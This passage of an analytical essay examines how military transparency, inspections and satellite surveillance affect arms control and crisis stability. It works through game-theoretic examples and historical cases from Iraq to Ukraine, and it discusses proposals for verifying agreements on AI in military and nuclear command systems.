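In a simplified version of their model, a state has promised not to build a weapon. A secret programme would cost it 1 point a year and have a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and success would be worth 50 points. Cheating would therefore gain the state an average of 4 points a year. But the state would lose the agreement, which is worth 10 points to it, if the programme succeeded or if inspectors found it first. For the state to comply, the inspectors need at least a one in three chance each year of finding a programme that has not yet succeeded.

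Inspections can also tempt the inspecting government to attack, because they reveal the other side's secrets. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 60 to that government and that attacking would be worth 50 without inspections. If every 10 percentage points added to the chance of detecting a violation also reveal secrets that add 4 to the value of attacking, the government will attack once that chance rises above 25%. The inspected state will comply only if the chance is at least 33%, so no agreement is possible. If better-designed inspections add only 2 for every 10 points, any chance of detection between 33% and 50% will work.

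Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspections of his palaces could have shown outsiders how to kill him. He had good reason to fear this, since the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

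Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in store. While negotiating the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors less access. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

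The treaty is an imperfect test of the theory. The sensor made inspections safer, but the Soviet leadership had also come to believe that the military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country. A government more afraid of attack might have rejected the same sensor.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that agreements become easier if a trusted third party does the inspecting, if the societies are open, or if better sensors let each side check the other without visits. Satellites made the first limits on American and Soviet missiles possible, and AI could do the same by counting weapons more accurately. But their model includes only the military advantage a state gains from its rival's cooperation. A system that can count launchers without inspectors may also be able to target them, so the conflict between transparency and security would remain even without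 an agreement.

### Openness that makes a crisis worse

Information can mislead a government even if it reveals no targets. The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969. They judged that neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that transparency often made matters worse. Its effect was unclear in the First World War, and in one case secrecy seems to have helped the two sides calm down.

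In 1967, Nasser could read Israeli newspapers, which emphasised Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements and reported deep divisions over how to respond to Egypt. Finel and Lord think this gave him so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed. He concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis. Egypt's view of Israel's political arguments and Israel's view of Egypt's aircraft both made war more likely.

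The press played a similar part in 1898, when Britain and France quarrelled over territory on the upper Nile. Newspapers in both countries printed threats and gave less space to conciliatory remarks. The two governments avoided war by negotiating in secret, but only because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

Seven crises are too few to show how often openness does harm, and most of the evidence concerns free speech and newspapers, which are noisier sources of information than an agreed flight over an airbase. Lord's later book applies more directly to military observation. She warns that information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*).

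### Satellites and the risk of attack

States have watched one another from space since 1960 without a treaty permitting it, so observation can be studied on a larger scale. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Serious disputes were less likely if either side had such satellites, and least likely if both did. Countries with satellites were also less likely to suffer a major attack. According to Early and Gartzke's article for the Lowy Institute, this held after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

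Even one-sided satellite surveillance was associated with fewer serious disputes, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument about one-sided transparency. But most early owners of these satellites also had nuclear weapons, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. For most of the period, satellites were also much better at finding armies than at tracking truck-mounted missiles, so they could reveal an invasion force without enabling their owner to disarm a nuclear rival.

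Early and Gartzke's explanation suggests another reason AI might have a different effect. A satellite keeps working even when everyone knows about it, unlike secret access to a computer network. Its owner can therefore use the advantage openly in negotiations, and a rival that knows it is at a disadvantage will usually make concessions. AI software that finds launchers in satellite photographs would make the advantage secret again.

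States have also tried to gain a military advantage from satellites. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that both sides faced in the early Cold War. But *Hunting the Red Bear* (Elliott School of International Affairs, 2024) reports that newly declassified documents show American satellites were also part of a Pentagon effort to gain a military edge over the Soviet Union. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* recounts that France refused to keep selling satellite images to Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which left the United States with a temporary monopoly. The coalition then moved two army corps far to the west for its main attack without Iraq noticing.

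Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that an aggressor may attack even when others can see its preparations. Shortly before the invasion, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority that the loss of surprise would make it more expensive and might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. Putin used the visible build-up to make demands, and then attacked. In 360info, they later compared satellites to security cameras, which deter many criminals but not all of them. The warning still helped Ukraine and its allies prepare, but the satellite photographs could not reassure them because they correctly showed an army ready to invade.

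### Transparency about AI and nuclear systems

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for the main nuclear powers to make this a formal commitment. It also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

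Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It argues that AI may be a better subject for agreement than nuclear weapons, because concern about AI has already produced some cooperation. It also thinks that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. Slow adoption seems more plausible for command systems, which governments change cautiously, than for software that analyses photographs. An article in War on the Rocks adds that rivals have controlled arms in tense periods as well as calm ones.

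Such agreements would be difficult to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running on distinct hardware. This could help inspectors identify a military system, but they would still have to find out whether it was tracking launchers or scheduling repairs.

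In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They want technical work to begin before an agreement seems likely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. American and Soviet scientists set a useful precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, their governments ratified a long-delayed treaty limiting the size of such tests.

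The two states in the island crisis might do better to reveal the military preparations their software could support than the software itself. The leading state could let observers count the bombers on its runways, which would reveal little about its AI. It could also follow Schelling's idea of agreeing not to look, and keep its drones away from the lagging state's garrisons. The lagging state could check whether the drones stayed away, but not whether the leading state had stopped searching old satellite photographs, so the agreement would only partly restore the launchers' protection.

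A leading state has a selfish reason to accept such limits, because a frightened rival may fire at it. Suppose the leading state thinks there is a 10% chance that the lagging state will panic during the crisis and destroy six cities. If admitting observers cut this to 2%, it would save about half a city on average. But the leading state might lose the ability to launch a surprise attack that would reduce its losses in a full-scale war from 60 cities to six. On these figures, it should admit the observers unless it sees more than about a 0.9% chance both that the lagging state will attack on purpose and that the leading state could strike first in time. It would therefore accept if it were confident that its rival only wanted to be safe, and would probably refuse if it suspected its rival of planning a war.
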